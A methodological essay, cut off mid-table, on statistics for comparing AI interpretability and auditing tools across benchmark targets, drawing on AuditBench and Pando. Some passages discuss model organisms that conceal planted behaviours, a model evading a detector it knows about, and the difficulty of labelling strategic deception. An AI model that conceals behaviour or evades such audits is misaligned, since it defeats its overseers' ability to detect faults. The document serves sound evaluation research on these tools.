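Many researchers read an I-squared of 91 per cent as a sign that an effect varies enormously. Higgins and López-López (2025), in *Reflections on the I-squared index for measuring inconsistency in meta-analysis*, explain why this is wrong. Higgins helped to introduce the index in 2002. I-squared compares real variation with noise, so it rises when measurements become more precise, even if the true effects stay exactly the same. The form of the formula that McGuinness, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) use in *Quantifying inconsistency in one-stage individual participant data meta-analyses of treatment-covariate interactions* makes this plain:

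I² = tau² / (tau² + typical s²)

The table applies it to four cases in which A's mean lead is always 16.9 points.

| Standard error of each lead | tau | I-squared | Range of 95% of true leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.7 | 16.1 | 45% | −15 to 48 |
| 5 | 16.1 | 91% | −15 to 48 |
| 1 | 16.1 | 99.6% | −15 to 48 |
| 0.31 | 1.0 | 91% | 15 to 19 |

In the first three rows, the true leads vary equally and only the precision changes. The second and fourth rows have the same I-squared, but A sometimes loses in one and almost never loses in the other. The first row is realistic for interpretability: with the 16 runs per target that Sheshadri and colleagues used in AuditBench, the difference between two tools on one target can have a standard error of nearly 18 points. A benchmark with automatic scoring might have thousands of items per target and an I-squared close to 100 per cent, even if the lead varies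 too little to matter.

The same effect occurs in medicine. In 134 meta-analyses of how common various conditions are, the median I-squared was 96.9 per cent, largely because such surveys are often very large. Higgins and others tentatively proposed the labels "low", "moderate" and "high" for values of 25, 50 and 75 per cent in randomised trials, and Higgins and López-López regret that these labels have spread to fields where they don't fit. I-squared can also depend on the estimator used to calculate it. For 13 trials of a tuberculosis vaccine, different estimators gave values from 47 to 94 per cent. Higgins and López-López recommend tau for describing the actual amount of variation, and a prediction interval for showing it.

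Tau is in percentage points here, so it can't be compared directly with a tau from a study that uses another unit. Some statisticians have therefore looked for a proportion that doesn't depend on sample size. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *An alternative measure for quantifying the heterogeneity in meta-analysis*, replace the noise in the formula with the variation between individual people, which stays the same however many people a study recruits. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *An absolute measure of heterogeneity for lnOR in meta-analysis*, extend this to outcomes that are either success or failure. They measure effects as differences in log odds, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Their measure is

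tau² / (tau² + π²/3)

with tau in log odds. The constant π²/3, about 3.29, is the variance of the logistic distribution that they assume lies behind each yes-or-no result.

This solves the problem of sample size, but it can still mislead someone choosing between methods, because variation that is small compared with the differences between individual items can be large enough to change which method is better. Suppose A's average lead is 0.8 in log odds, which would raise a success rate of 50 per cent to 69 per cent, and tau is also 0.8. The measure is then 0.64/3.93, or 16 per cent, which counts as "low" heterogeneity on the scale that the 2026 paper adopts. Yet A would be the worse method in about 16 per cent of settings.

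For that decision, it is useful to compare tau with the mean lead. Boos, Brownie and Zhang (1996), in *Estimating the Magnitude of Interaction*, propose dividing tau by the mean. If the true effects are normally distributed, a ratio of 0.5 implies that the effect is reversed in about 2 per cent of subgroups, a ratio of 1 in about 16 per cent, and a ratio of 2 in about 31 per cent. In the eight-target example, the ratio is 0.96. The ratio becomes unstable when the mean is close to zero, but in that case neither method leads by much on average.

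### Testing for a crossover

None of these measures tests whether A is truly worse than B on any of the targets already tried. In medicine, a crossover of this kind can be deadly. *Multiple testing when many p-values are uniformly conservative* (Zhao, Small and Su, 2017) cites a trial in which tranexamic acid reduced deaths from bleeding when patients received it within three hours of an injury and increased them when they received it later.

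Gail and Simon published the standard test for a crossover in 1985. *The FREQ Procedure*, part of the manual for the statistics package SAS, gives the formulas. For each setting, we divide the lead by its standard error and square the result. We add these values separately for the settings where A is ahead and those where B is ahead. The test uses the smaller total because a crossover needs convincing evidence in both directions.

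In the example, A's six leads give (1,600 + 1,225 + 900 + 400 + 100 + 25)/25 = 170, and its single deficit gives 25/25 = 1. The test statistic is the smaller of these, 1. With eight targets, it would have to exceed about 9.3 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, and the p-value is 0.80. A deficit of 5 points with a standard error of 5 is no evidence that A is worse on the last target. The deficit would have to be more than 15 points for the result to be significant.

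This result is compatible with a prediction interval that extends below zero. The Gail-Simon test checks for strong evidence of a reversal among these eight targets. The prediction interval estimates where the true lead on a ninth target might fall, using the overall spread and assuming that true leads are normally distributed.

A non-significant result from the Gail-Simon test is also weak evidence that no crossover exists. Boos and colleagues describe a ten-centre trial with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the average effect. The treatment helps in eight centres, by one and a half times the average effect, and does harm equal in size to the average effect in the other two. The Gail-Simon test would detect this crossover at most 35 per cent of the time. In one of their simulations, ordinary tests found the average benefit 94 per cent of the time and variation between subgroups 77 per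 cent of the time, but the Gail-Simon test found the crossover only 4 per cent of the time. Boos and colleagues warn that researchers may ignore variation that matters because of such a result.

The AuditBench results suggest a crossover, in which white-box tools help on some kinds of target and hurt on others compared with plain chat, but they fall well short of proving it. Applying the test to the four kinds of target, with approximate standard errors based on the number of runs, gives a p-value of about 0.25.

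Newer tests have more power. Zhao and colleagues point out that settings where A is far ahead contain no information about where A might be behind, but older methods still correct for them. Suppose 100 settings give two p-values of 0.001 and 98 p-values of 1. The usual Bonferroni correction multiplies the smallest p-value by 100, which gives 0.1. Their method keeps only the p-values below a threshold chosen in advance, such as 0.5, and divides them by the threshold. That leaves two values of 0.002, and correcting for two tests gives 0.004. On data that Gail and Simon analysed, *Simultaneous directional inference* (2023) reports a p-value of 0.088 from their original test and 0.04 from one of the newer kind. The new method still finds little evidence in the eight-target example, where a threshold of 0.5 gives a p-value of 0.63.

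### Explaining the variation

If A's lead varies, a user would like to know what it depends on. Meta-regression estimates this by relating the lead to properties of the settings:

true lead in setting j = β₀ + β₁ × xⱼ + remaining variation

Here xⱼ is a property of setting j, such as the size of the target model or whether its developers trained it on documents (1 if they did, 0 if not). The coefficient β₁ is the expected change in A's lead when x rises by one, and a separate tau measures the variation that x doesn't explain.

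Suppose the first four targets in the example learned their behaviour from documents and the last four from transcripts. A's mean lead is 31.3 points in the first group and 2.5 in the second, so β₁ is 28.8. Tau falls from 16.1 to 5.7, which means that the type of training accounts for 88 per cent of the variance in the true lead. The single prediction interval from −25 to 59 becomes two much more useful ones:

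| Type of target | Mean lead | Prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on documents | 31.3 | 14 to 49 |
| Trained on transcripts | 2.5 | −15 to 20 |

An auditor who knows that the next target belongs to the first group can choose A with some confidence. For the second group, the data give little reason to prefer one method over the other.

This analysis is easy to abuse. If a property unrelated to A's lead splits eight targets into two groups of four, there is a 1 in 35 chance that the four largest leads fall in the same group. If researchers try 20 unrelated properties like this, there is a 44 per cent chance that at least one puts the four largest leads together. *Investigations of Heterogeneity in Diagnostic Test Accuracy Meta-Analysis* (Mischinger, Ernst and colleagues, 2026) cites a rule of thumb from the Cochrane Handbook, a standard guide to medical reviews, that calls for at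 least ten studies for each property. By that standard, eight targets are too few to test even one property.

Medical researchers often don't follow the advice either. Mischinger and colleagues examined 100 meta-analyses of diagnostic tests published in 2024, 61 of which looked for causes of variation. Each subgroup typically contained about six studies. Only 43 of the 61 had a protocol, and only 19 of those fully specified the analyses in advance. The reviews that found at least one significant difference had tested more properties, as one would expect if some of the findings were due to chance.

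Benchmark designers can build targets so that the properties of interest vary independently, whereas medical reviewers have to accept whatever trials exist. AuditBench has targets built this way, so a regression on its results could separate the effect of training on documents from the effect of concealment.

### Are benchmark settings like medical trials?

The formulas assume that the settings are independent draws from one population and that leads can take any value. Benchmarks violate these assumptions in several ways.

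Benchmark settings are not a random sample. Medical trials aren't either, but they study real patients with the disease, whereas a model organism is a stand-in for the models that auditors care about. The prediction interval applies to a new target only if that target resembles the old ones, and the calculation doesn't test whether it does. With only the first four targets in the example, the estimate of tau would be 6.9 points instead of 16.1, because nothing in the data would show that transcript-trained targets behave differently.

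Settings also share models and data. If two targets come from the same base model, whatever helps A on one will probably help it on the other. Suppose the true leads on eight targets have a correlation of 0.3 with each other. Ignoring measurement noise, they estimate the population's average lead only as precisely as 8/(1 + 7 × 0.3), or about 2.6, independent targets would. The usual formulas would treat them as eight independent targets and produce intervals that are too narrow.

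One way to measure this variation is a cluster bootstrap, in which researchers repeatedly draw base models at random, with all their targets, and recalculate the average each time. The spread of the results shows how much the average depends on the choice of base models. Another way is a multilevel model, which gives each source of variation, such as base models, tasks or individual targets, its own standard deviation. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared the two methods on language-model benchmarks. In a test with AI agents, the multilevel model's estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the cluster bootstrap's.

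Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, show what a multilevel model can reveal. They studied nine benchmarks from a public leaderboard for AI agents. Each agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and turns its replies into actions. They asked how reliably each benchmark ranks the language models, apart from the scaffolds:

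reliability = M / (M + T/nₜ + S/nₛ + E/(nₜ × nₛ))

M is the variance of lasting differences between models. T measures how much a model's relative performance depends on the task, S measures how much it depends on the scaffold, and E is the remaining variation. There are nₜ tasks and nₛ scaffolds. A reliability of 1 would mean the ranking reflects only lasting differences.

Adding tasks shrinks the terms with T and E but leaves S/nₛ unchanged. On the nine benchmarks, rankings of fixed combinations of model and scaffold had a reliability of at least 0.935, but rankings of models alone had reliabilities from 0.148 to 0.841. Even infinitely many similar tasks would have raised the reliability for models alone by no more than 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark with 300 tasks and two scaffolds, it would have risen only from 0.148 to 0.153. For ranking models across many kinds of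 task, spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75.

In interpretability, the equivalent of a scaffold is whatever surrounds the method, such as the AI agent that uses an auditing tool. AuditBench's audits use one investigator agent, so repeating them on more targets cannot show whether different tools would work best with another agent. Its targets also all come from one base model, so neither a multilevel model nor a cluster bootstrap can use them to estimate variation between base models.

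### What can be learned from a handful of settings?

Tau is hard to estimate from a few settings. In the eight-target example, a 95 per cent confidence interval for tau runs from 10 to 34 points. With three targets and the same observed spread, it would run from 7 to 106, although a standard deviation above 100 is impossible for leads that must lie between −100 and 100.

This uncertainty affects the prediction interval too. Mátrai and colleagues note that the usual multiplier, t with K − 2 degrees of freedom, has no convincing theoretical basis. Some software uses 1.96 instead, which would give an interval from −17 to 51 in the example. In simulations resembling the seven vortioxetine trials, most methods produced "95 per cent" intervals that covered only 80 to 90 per cent of true effects on average. A bootstrap method averaged 94 per cent, but coverage varied widely from one interval to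 another. In a simulation with five studies, 60 per cent of the bootstrap intervals covered more than 99 per cent of the true effects, while a few covered as little as 20 per cent. A single interval from a few settings may therefore be much too wide or much too narrow. Kronthaler and Held (2025), in *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis based on confidence distributions and Edgington's method*, present another method that allows for uncertainty in tau. In their simulations, it usually achieved the intended average coverage with more than three studies, while methods that ignored this uncertainty usually did not.

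Another remedy is a Bayesian analysis, which starts with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what is plausible before seeing the data, and updates it with the results. A prior can rule out a tau of 106 points from the start. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example with two models and three question-answering tasks. A bootstrap interval for the difference in average accuracy, from −0.059 to 0.0097, included zero even though there was a real difference, partly because one task had few questions. A multilevel model with prior information about performance on the tasks reduced the influence of that task's noise.

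However, the improvement depends on how good the prior is. With three targets, the data can hardly distinguish a tau of 10 from one of 40, so where the estimate falls within that range depends mostly on what the researcher assumed. Hardy and colleagues similarly note that a prior will produce an estimate even for comparisons that no data connect, but that such an estimate isn't evidence. Their own results are uncertain where there were few scaffolds. On Online-Mind2Web, for example, they estimated the agreement between rankings from different scaffolds at 0.151, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.004 to 0.577.

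### When scores reach their limits

If B succeeds 95 per cent of the time, A can't lead by more than 5 points, however good it is. A's lead may therefore vary between settings just because some of them are easy. The normal model doesn't account for this limit. Its prediction interval in the example goes up to 59 points, a lead that is impossible on any target where B scores above 41 per cent.

Hardy and colleagues model each success or failure in log odds, which deals with part of the problem. An advantage of 0.8 in log odds raises a success rate of 50 per cent by 19 points, but raises a rate of 95 per cent by only 2.7. If A has this advantage in both settings, tau is zero in log odds, but the same results show a large variation in percentage points. Both descriptions are correct, but log odds are better for studying how the methods work, and percentage points are better for deciding whether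 A is worth using on an easy target.

Changing the scale can't recover information that a test never collected. If both methods succeed on every item, or both fail on every item, the data contain almost no evidence about which is better. A multilevel model can still produce an estimate by using the pattern from other settings, but it has to assume that the same pattern holds in this setting. According to guidance on benchmark statistics from NIST, the US standards agency, such models estimate accuracy about as well as simpler methods, and uncertainty more efficiently, when they fit the data well. They need more assumptions, but also provide some ways to check them.

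### Has anyone measured this for interpretability methods?

No comparison of interpretability methods appears to have reported tau or a prediction interval for one method's lead over another. AuditBench comes closest with its breakdown by type of training, which shows some of the variation but doesn't summarise it in a single number.

Multilevel models are also rare outside interpretability. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters* describes them as "largely absent from AI evaluation practice", even though the software exists. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), of the UK AI Security Institute, developed *HiBayES* for evaluations with several levels and little data. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses it to check whether evaluations can end early without changing their conclusions, and pools the results with a Bayesian random-effects model. Even in meta-analysis, reporting is incomplete.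 *What can we learn from 1,000 meta-analyses across 10 different disciplines?* found that only 26 per cent gave tau or its square.

Some interpretability benchmarks already have the necessary data. AuditBench has enough targets to estimate tau for any pair of tools much better than in the eight-target example, even though the lead measured on each target is imprecise. The estimate would show how much the tools' relative performance depends on the hidden behaviour and on how developers planted and concealed it. Extending the estimate to other base models would require new targets.

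## When does an average win show real superiority?

A method can win on average and still be much worse on some targets, so an average win alone doesn't show that the method is better. The strongest additional evidence is that it does better in every setting. The next strongest is that it has the higher average under every weighting a reasonable user would choose. The weakest evidence that is still sufficient is a higher average over a representative sample of the settings that matter.

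### Better in every setting

A method dominates a rival if it scores at least as well in every setting and better in at least one. In Pando, RelP beats the examples alone on all three types of model: those that explain themselves faithfully, those that mislead, and those not trained to explain themselves. An auditor choosing between these two can therefore pick RelP without knowing which type of model they have. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, writes that nearly everyone accepts the advice to respect dominance, but that there is no clearly best way to choose among undominated options.

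Dominance doesn't require metrics to share a unit. *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices* (Foster, McGillivray and Seth, 2012) points out that dominance still holds after any change to a metric's scale that keeps the scores in the same order, so it applies even when the size of the gaps between scores is meaningless.

The main objection is that close competitors rarely dominate each other. Foster and colleagues examined 2004 data from the Human Development Index, using its traditional formula, a plain average of scores for health, education and living standards. One country dominated the other in 69.7 per cent of pairs among all 177 countries, but in only 4 of the 45 pairs among the top ten. Dominance is probably also rare among the best few interpretability methods.

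Noise makes real dominance hard to observe. If A is truly better than B by one standard error in each of eight settings, it will lead in all eight only 25 per cent of the time. Dominance in the tested settings also doesn't guarantee that A will be better in a new one.

### Better under every reasonable weighting

Suppose method A leads method B by 0.20 on one kind of target and trails by 0.05 on another. B has the higher weighted mean only if the second kind gets more than 80 per cent of the weight. Users who disagree about that weight, but all put it between 30 and 70 per cent, can still agree that A is better on average.

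This condition is weaker than dominance only if we exclude some weightings. Foster and colleagues prove that a method wins under all possible weights exactly when it is at least as good in every component, because a critic could otherwise put all the weight on the component where it loses. They also propose a measure of how much disagreement a ranking can survive:

robustness = lead at the chosen weights / (lead at the chosen weights + largest deficit at any other weights)

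The robustness of a lead is the share of the total weight that a critic could reassign in any way without reversing the order. If no weighting reverses it, robustness is 1. Equal leads in an average can differ greatly in robustness, and so can deserve very different amounts of trust. In 2004, Australia led Sweden on the Human Development Index by 0.006, and Ireland led Canada by the same amount. Australia was ahead on all three components, so its lead had a robustness of 1. Canada was well ahead of Ireland on health, so Ireland's lead had a robustness of only 0.14.

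Another approach is to calculate the share of acceptable weightings that give the same result. Chen and Jagadish (2026), in *The General Stability of Ranking*, illustrate it with two job candidates. One candidate scores 97 for aptitude and 95 for experience, while the other scores 99 and 89. The second wins only if aptitude has more than three quarters of the weight. If every weight from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the first candidate wins 75 per cent of the time. Chen and Jagadish instead treat pairs of weights as directions in a quarter circle, which gives about 80 per cent. The share therefore depends on which weights are assumed to be likely. They also caution that a stable ranking isn't necessarily the most appropriate one.

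The main objection to this condition is that someone must decide which weightings are reasonable. One response is to let users decide. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) found that rankings of language models on LMArena differ substantially between prompt categories, and introduced a tool that lets people weight the categories themselves.

Offering many weightings creates a statistical problem if developers keep reusing the same test data. When a leaderboard publishes only new records on one average, developers learn little about the peculiarities of its test items. With many weightings, many more models can set records, and developers learn more about the test items from each one. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, calculate how large a test set must be to give accurate best scores when developers submit k models, adapting each to earlier feedback.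 The required size grows with log k for a fixed number of criteria, but it grows much faster, with √k, once the number of criteria reaches a constant multiple of log k.

Allouah and Duchi also deliberately attacked four language-model benchmarks. Each submission was a random rule for sending prompts to one of two models, and the final entry combined earlier rules by majority vote. When the leaderboard showed the task scores of every submission that no earlier one dominated, 95 per cent of trials ended with the final entry ranked first on the reused data but not on held-out data. When the leaderboard showed only new record averages, the figure was 49 per cent. The attacks used thousands of submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development has the same effect. An interpretability benchmark with a dozen entries is at much lower risk, but a claim that a method wins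 under every reasonable weighting is more convincing on data that developers haven't already used.

### The break-even weight

When there are two kinds of setting, one number summarises how the winner depends on the weights. Let A lead B by an average of a on the first kind and trail by an average of b on the second. If the second kind makes up a share p of the total, then

A's average lead = (1 − p) × a − p × b

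This is zero when

p = a / (a + b)

which is the break-even weight. A wins below it and B wins above it. In the report's first invented table, A led B by 0.25 on planted behaviours and trailed by 0.15 on natural ones, so the break-even weight is 0.25/0.40, or 62.5 per cent. A won the plain mean because only half the settings had natural behaviours.

The same calculation applies to two of the methods in Pando. With equal weights on the three types of model, RelP averages about 79.3 per cent and prompting for a reason averages about 77.1. RelP scores 2.4 points lower than prompting on models that explain themselves faithfully, 3.3 points higher on models with no training in explanation, and 5.6 points higher on models that mislead. If the last two types are equally common, RelP's average lead on them is 4.45 points, so prompting has the higher overall average once faithful models make up more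 than 4.45/(4.45 + 2.4), or about 65 per cent, of cases.

| Models that don't explain themselves faithfully | RelP's lead on them | Break-even share of faithful models |
|---|---|---|
| All have no training in explanation | 3.3 points | 58% |
| Half have no training, half mislead | 4.45 points | 65% |
| All mislead | 5.6 points | 70% |

The ranking therefore depends on what share of the target models one expects to give their true reasons. Somebody who expects four fifths to do so should prefer prompting, and somebody who expects half should prefer RelP. RelP won on the published average because Zhong and colleagues trained equal numbers of models that do and don't give their true reasons. That split suits a controlled experiment but isn't a forecast of how many real models will be honest.

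The break-even weight is also only an estimate. If we treat the published scores as independent, its 95 per cent interval starts at about 35 per cent and extends to at least 100, so the data don't rule out RelP being at least as good even when every model is honest. A paired analysis would probably narrow the interval, since both methods faced the same models. The harm done by false explanations is clearer. On misleading models, the rules proposed with the help of prompting mentioned the decoy fields 21.8 per cent of the time, against 15.2 per cent expected by chance.

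### Better on average over a representative sample

If the test settings are a random sample of the settings a user will face, nobody has to choose weights for the average, because the sample contains each kind of setting in roughly the right proportion. Suppose an auditor draws 40 targets at random from the models awaiting audit, and method A finds the problem in 26 of them and method B in 20. The best estimate is that A will succeed on 65 per cent of the rest and B on 50 per cent.

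This condition allows A to be worse on a whole class of targets, as long as it gains more elsewhere. The main objection is that nobody can draw the sample for the uses that matter most, because the relevant models don't exist yet or nobody knows which of them have a problem.

### Stochastic dominance

Besides the mean, a representative sample shows how often each method does very badly or very well. Method A has first-order stochastic dominance over B if, for every score threshold, A is at least as likely as B to reach it, and for at least one threshold A is more likely. If the settings are equally likely, we can check this by sorting each method's scores and comparing best with best, second best with second best, and so on.

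| Method | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Target 4 | Scores in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.90, 0.70, 0.50, 0.30 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.80, 0.60, 0.40, 0.20 |

A's sorted scores are higher than B's in every position, so A dominates B in this sense, even though B does better on three of the four targets. This is possible because dominance compares only the two overall distributions and ignores which score came from which target. Someone who will face one of these targets at random, and simply prefers higher scores, should choose A, but B is the better choice if they know that the next target resembles target 3.

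Second-order stochastic dominance is easier to satisfy than first-order dominance. It requires the average of A's worst scores to be at least as high as the average of B's, whether we take the worst tenth, the worst half or any other share. Anyone who prefers higher scores and dislikes risk should then choose A. In the first invented table, B scored 0.60 everywhere, while C scored 0.40 twice and 0.70 twice. C's worst half averages 0.40 and all its scores average 0.55, so B dominates C in the second-order sense. B does not dominate C in the first-order sense, because only C reaches 0.70. But C beats B on both natural behaviours, so an auditor of ordinary models who relied on second-order dominance would choose the wrong method.

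*Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2023) used both kinds of dominance to compare language models on a combination of eight metrics. Flan-T5 came close to last in all the dominance rankings but sixth by mean win rate, which doesn't measure how badly a model fails when it loses. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (2022) extends stochastic dominance to comparisons over many datasets and several metrics at once, and notes that machine-learning research has rarely used it.

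### Why safety uses strain the average

Dangerous cases may be rare in the test set. Suppose 95 of 100 targets have ordinary faults and five actively conceal a dangerous one. Method A finds 80 per cent of the ordinary faults and none of the concealed ones, while method B finds 70 per cent of the ordinary faults and 80 per cent of the concealed ones. A has the higher average, 76 per cent to 70.5, but it misses all the dangerous faults that the audit was probably meant to find.

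The average also counts every miss equally. On these targets, A misses four more concealed faults than B, and B misses 9.5 more ordinary ones. B is the better choice if missing a concealed fault is more than about 2.4 times as bad as missing an ordinary one. The Pando result can also change when some errors do more harm than others. If 90 per cent of models were faithful and the other two types were equally common, prompting would be more accurate on average. RelP would still be preferable if a wrong prediction about a misleading model did more than about seven times as much harm as one about any other model.

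More fundamentally, a model that conceals its behaviour isn't a random draw from the models in a benchmark. Even without scheming, repeated screening changes the population. Suppose two kinds of fault are equally common, and a tool detects one kind 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, so its average success rate is 50 per cent. If developers remove every model that the tool flags, nine tenths of the remaining faults are of the kind it usually misses, and its average success rate falls to 18 per cent. A model that knows about the tool and tries to evade it could cause a larger fall.

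Researchers can't easily correct this by adding the right test cases. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that the field lacks examples it can confidently label as strategic deception, in which a model systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. They contrast a poker player's bluff, which fits this description, with an opossum playing dead. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably closer to the opossum, since it may just be carrying out a learned response. A model told to play a deceptive character is similarly ambiguous, because it may only be following instructions.

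Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind warn that a detector could identify strategic deception perfectly and still not flag learned reflexes. A benchmark made up of reflexes could then rank the best detector last. They judge several remedies, including model organisms and cases found in ordinary use, to be valuable but insufficient on their own.

### Worst groups, lower quantiles and regret

Instead of using the mean, one can rank methods by their score on the worst group of settings, or by a low quantile, such as the score that a method exceeds in 90 per cent of settings. A third option is the minimax-regret rule, which picks the method whose largest regret is smallest. Regret is the gap between a method's score in a setting and the best score any available method achieves there. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that people sometimes confuse this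 rule with picking the method whose worst score is highest, although the two rules agree only in special cases.

Applied to the three types of model in Pando, the criteria give these results, with accuracy in per cent and regret in percentage points:

| Method | Mean | Worst group | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 79.3 | 78.7 | 2.4 |
| Plain gradients | 77.1 | 75.8 | 6.0 |
| Prompting for a reason | 77.1 | 73.1 | 5.6 |
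| Examples only | 74.3 | 73.0 | 8.8 |

RelP ranks first on all three criteria, which is a better argument for it than the mean alone. Second place depends on the criterion. Plain gradients and prompting have the same mean, but plain gradients score higher on their worst group, while prompting has a slightly smaller maximum regret because it is the best method on faithful models. The 0.4-point difference in regret is well within the noise.

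Worst-case criteria are generally noisy because they use only a small part of the data. On the hardest kind of target in AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 22.2 per cent, compared with 51.3 per cent on the easiest. With 224 runs per configuration, each rate on the hardest kind has a standard error of about 2.8 points. If all 13 configurations were equally good there, the highest measured rate would exceed the true rate by about 4.6 points on average, so chance could decide which configuration ranks first by worst group.

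Picking out the lowest score also makes a method look worse than it is. If a method's true success rate is 0.5 in each of ten groups, its lowest observed group score will average about 0.31 with 16 runs per group and about 0.42 with 100. Comparing the worst groups of two methods is therefore unfair if the methods have different numbers of runs.

Worst-group rankings can also be too pessimistic. They place a method that scores 0.31 in all four groups above one that scores 0.90 in three groups and 0.30 in the fourth. The ranking also depends on how researchers define the groups. In the first invented table, if we separate planted behaviours from natural ones, A's worst group averages 0.45 and B wins with 0.60. If we pair setting 1 with setting 4 and setting 2 with setting 3, both of A's groups average 0.65 and A wins.

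A low quantile is less sensitive to one strange result, but it doesn't reflect how bad the scores below it are. An average over the worst tenth or quarter of settings does. Both measures need many settings, since the worst tenth of eight targets is less than one target. They also depend on how often difficult targets appear in the test set, so a dangerous type of target that makes up only 2 per cent of the set may hardly affect either measure.

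Regret is less pessimistic because it doesn't penalise a method for a setting in which every method fails, but it depends on which methods are available. The AI research agent in Pando found a method that scored 79.5 per cent on misleading models. Adding that method to the table raises prompting's maximum regret to 6.4 points, while that of plain gradients stays at 6.0, provided that the new method doesn't beat prompting on faithful models. The order of prompting and plain gradients then reverses, although their scores haven't changed. According to *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022), critics have recognised this violation of independence of irrelevant alternatives ever since Leonard Savage's original paper on regret in 1951.

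### When the best tool isn't in the best pair

All these criteria assume that the auditor will use one method. An auditor who can use two should care about what each finds that the other misses. Imagine ten faults and three tools:

| Tool | Faults it finds | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 6 |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 | 5 |
| C | 4, 5, 6, 9, 10 | 5 |

A is the best single tool, but A combined with either B or C finds only eight of the ten faults. B and C together find all ten.

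AuditBench provides a real example of complementary strengths. Sheshadri and colleagues found that an agent with summaries of Petri's conversations succeeded in 30.9 per cent of audits, compared with 35.5 per cent for plain chat, so someone who saw only the averages would discard Petri. But on targets that agree with users even when the users are wrong, the agent with Petri found the behaviour in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for plain chat. On targets that withhold information when users might harm animals, it succeeded in 37 runs, compared with 60 for plain chat.

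If separate audits succeed independently and each behaviour is equally easy to find in all its targets, we can estimate what a second audit would add. For the targets that defer to users, one plain-chat audit has a 27 per cent chance of success. Adding a second plain-chat audit would raise this to 46 per cent, while adding a Petri audit instead would raise it to 74 per cent. For the animal-welfare targets, the chance is above 97 per cent with either addition. Sheshadri and colleagues highlighted these two behaviours because the contrast was large, so the gain over all 14 behaviours would be smaller.

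The gain also requires separate audits. The agent with the Petri summaries could chat with the target too, but it missed behaviours that plain chat usually finds because it relied too heavily on the summaries. Separate audits use more resources, and pooling their results combines the tools' false alarms as well as their discoveries.

A tool's value depends on which other tools the auditor already has. On one kind of target with a hidden bias against AI regulation, plain chat succeeded in 1 of 16 runs and sparse autoencoders raised the number to 8. But scaffolded text completion succeeded in 15, so an auditor who already used it would gain little from the autoencoders on that target. Scaffolded user sampling is more distinctive. It uncovered a habit of giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers in 15 of 16 runs on one kind of target and 14 of 16 on another, while plain chat rarely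 found the habit and none of the white-box tools helped.

### When the mean is the right criterion

Suppose a company must choose one method in advance for 1,000 audits of unknown targets. It expects the targets to resemble a random sample it has already tested, and it values every success equally, whichever target it comes from. Each method's expected number of successes is then 1,000 times its mean success rate, so the company should choose the method with the highest mean.

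This remains true when the method's lead varies widely. In the earlier example with eight targets, A's average lead was 16.9 points, and the prediction interval for a new target extended well below zero. If the targets are representative, choosing A for all 1,000 audits should still produce about 169 more successes than choosing B. A may lose on any particular target, but it is the better choice when nobody can predict which targets it will lose on.

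Using one method for every model may also reduce accuracy only slightly. If an auditor in Pando could recognise the faithful models and use prompting on those and RelP on the others, equally weighted accuracy would rise only from 79.3 to 80.1 per cent.

Averages also have theoretical support. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* notes that people who follow a set of reasonable axioms, which Savage first provided in 1954, must act as though they were maximising expected utility. Expected utility is itself an average, but it uses the value of each outcome instead of its raw score and weights that value by the outcome's probability. Much of the difficulty in safety uses therefore comes from averaging the wrong quantity with the wrong weights. If one missed deception does as much harm as fifty ordinary errors, the calculation can count it as fifty errors.

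The argument is weaker when users have no idea how likely each kind of target is. If they weight every kind equally, the result depends on how they divide targets into kinds. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) gives an example in which dividing one state of the world according to whether there is life on Mars changes which investment has the highest average. The review also describes axioms for choice under complete ignorance that exclude both equal weighting and minimax regret. They leave only rules based on each option's best and worst outcomes, which would ignore most of a score table. Auditors usually know something about their targets, such as how developers trained them, and even a rough estimate of how likely each kind is may be enough to show which side of the break-even weight applies.

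## How should results be reported when safety depends on the tool?

An auditor can calculate a break-even weight, or look for the targets on which a tool fails, only if the published comparison includes the necessary numbers. Suppose a laboratory publishes this invented summary:

> Tool A, which reads activations, finds the hidden behaviour in 53 per cent of audits, compared with 50 per cent for our best prompting method and 37 per cent for plain chat. Its lead over prompting is statistically significant (95 per cent confidence interval 0.2 to 5.8 points).

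The arithmetic is correct, but for the work this laboratory has in mind, prompting is probably the better choice.

### The same result in full

Here is what a full report of the comparison could contain.

The laboratory wants to audit models before release for behaviours that arose in ordinary training. Before testing, it gave 10 per cent of the weight to targets trained on documents, 30 per cent to targets trained on transcripts and 60 per cent to distilled targets, which learned the behaviour from another model's replies.

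**Conditions.** Each method had 40 tuning trials on three development targets, one of each type. The table excludes these targets. Each test target shows its planted behaviour in 45 to 55 per cent of relevant replies. No method could use the model as it was before the behaviour was planted. All three methods started from the same 100 questions on each target.

| Target | Type | Tool A | Prompting | Plain chat | A minus prompting |
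|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Documents | 90 | 60 | 50 | +30 |
| 2 | Documents | 86 | 76 | 48 | +10 |
| 3 | Documents | 86 | 62 | 36 | +24 |
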